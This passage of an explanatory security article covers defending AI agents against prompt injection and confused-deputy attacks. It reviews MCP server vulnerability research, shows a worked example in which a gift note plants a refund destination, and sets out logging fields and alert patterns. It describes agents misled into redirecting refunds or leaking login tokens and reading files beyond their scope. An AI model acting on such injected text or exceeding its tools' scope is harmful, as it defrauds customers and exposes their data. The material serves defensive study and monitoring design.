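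Huang, Tang and colleagues checked two of their automated classifiers against hand-labelled samples. The classifier for tools that exceed their stated purpose raised one false alarm and missed six cases among 300 tools. The classifier for path checks that an attacker can bypass raised seven false alarms and missed one case among 297 findings. They give no error counts for the 150 confirmed instances. In 136 of these, the tool returned the planted text, which proves that it read the file. MCP-FSD inferred the boundary that determines whether the tool should have been able to read that file, and the researchers did not measure how accurate these boundaries were.

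They reported 13 findings to developers, including two in Anthropic's Git server that received CVE numbers and fixes. One flaw let a tool add a file from outside the project to the project's pending changes, and another tool would then display the file's contents. The three-case test confirmed this flaw by running both calls in order. The only evidence for the other flaw is code analysis, and the official advisory credits a different researcher with the initial report.

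*MCPGuard: Automatically Detecting Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) surveys other people's tools. Some of these scanners search for known patterns and pass uncertain cases to a language model. In others, AI agents probe a server and write a report. The paper has no experiment, confirmed flaws or false-alarm rates of its own, so it offers less evidence than its subtitle suggests. Some of its authors work at Tencent, which makes one of the scanners.

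### What a log must hold

Tests before release won't find everything, so the shop also needs to detect attacks on the live system. Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* recommends recording the principal, the session and the prompt behind every action. To investigate the refund to Ben's card, the shop would need an entry like this:

```
user:       customer 2041, from the signed-in session
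session:    83f1, support assistant
source:     order_id from the refund button
            destination from the gift note by customer 7316
tool:       refund
arguments:  order 5532, card ending 9026, €40
decision:   denied, card not on the list; tool did not run
```

Without the source field, the entry would make it look as if Ana had tried to send her refund to a stranger's card. Bishop Fox makes the same point about confused deputy attacks, in which the victim's name appears on every log entry.

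The source is also the hardest field to fill in, because software can't reliably tell which text led a model to act. As a practical substitute, *ToolFence* (2026), an authorization system for agents, can label each argument value as coming from the user, a named tool's output or the model. The shop could add the identifiers of all documents in the model's context, so investigators can find the gift note even if the model reworded it.

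The component that enforces the rules should write the log, and the assistant should have no tool that can change it. Logs can also leak data, so the shop can store identifiers and status codes instead of the victim's full record, as Barach's scanner does. If another AI agent reads the log, any injected text in it could become a new attack.

### Which patterns should raise an alarm?

Park describes an agent that posts secret login tokens from a company's database in a public support thread without setting off an alert. He argues that conventional monitoring finds nothing unusual because the agent uses its own credentials and approved tools. That is true when monitoring judges each action separately, but a rule that compares actions can detect more.

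| Pattern | Example at the shop | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| One privileged action repeated across unrelated accounts | Refunds for 20 customers go to one card | A family shares a card |
| Record numbers in sequence | `get_orders` runs for 2041, 2042 and 2043 | A nightly job works through the list |
| The same refused call in many sessions | A product review triggers it for each reader | A new release contains a bug |
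| Private data read, then text written where outsiders can read it | Ana's address appears in a record that Ben can open | Ana asked to share it |
| A consequential argument taken from a stranger's text | A gift note supplies a refund destination | The sender made a genuine request |

The abuse of Meta's assistant lasted about six weeks. Stack Overflow singles out the repeated privileged action as the sign that could have exposed it. Detecting the repetition requires searching across sessions, because each takeover may look like a normal account recovery.

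Wang and colleagues describe monitors that support such rules. One records the chain of tool calls behind an action and raises an alert if a call exceeds its permitted scope. Another counts requests per access token. A third lets developers write rules about sequences of actions and apply them to live agents or stored logs, so the shop can search last month's log for a newly discovered attack.

People start to ignore alarms when there are too many. If the shop handles 1,000 refunds a day and a rule flags 1 percent of the honest ones, staff get about 300 false alarms a month. The shop can reserve immediate alerts for events that should almost never happen, such as a customer's session returning a record the customer has no right to see. Staff can review weaker signs once a day, unless several occur together.

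The forced calls can also test the logging. Each of the eight cases, including the four refusals, should leave one complete log entry, and a run of forced calls for consecutive customer numbers should set off the alarm.
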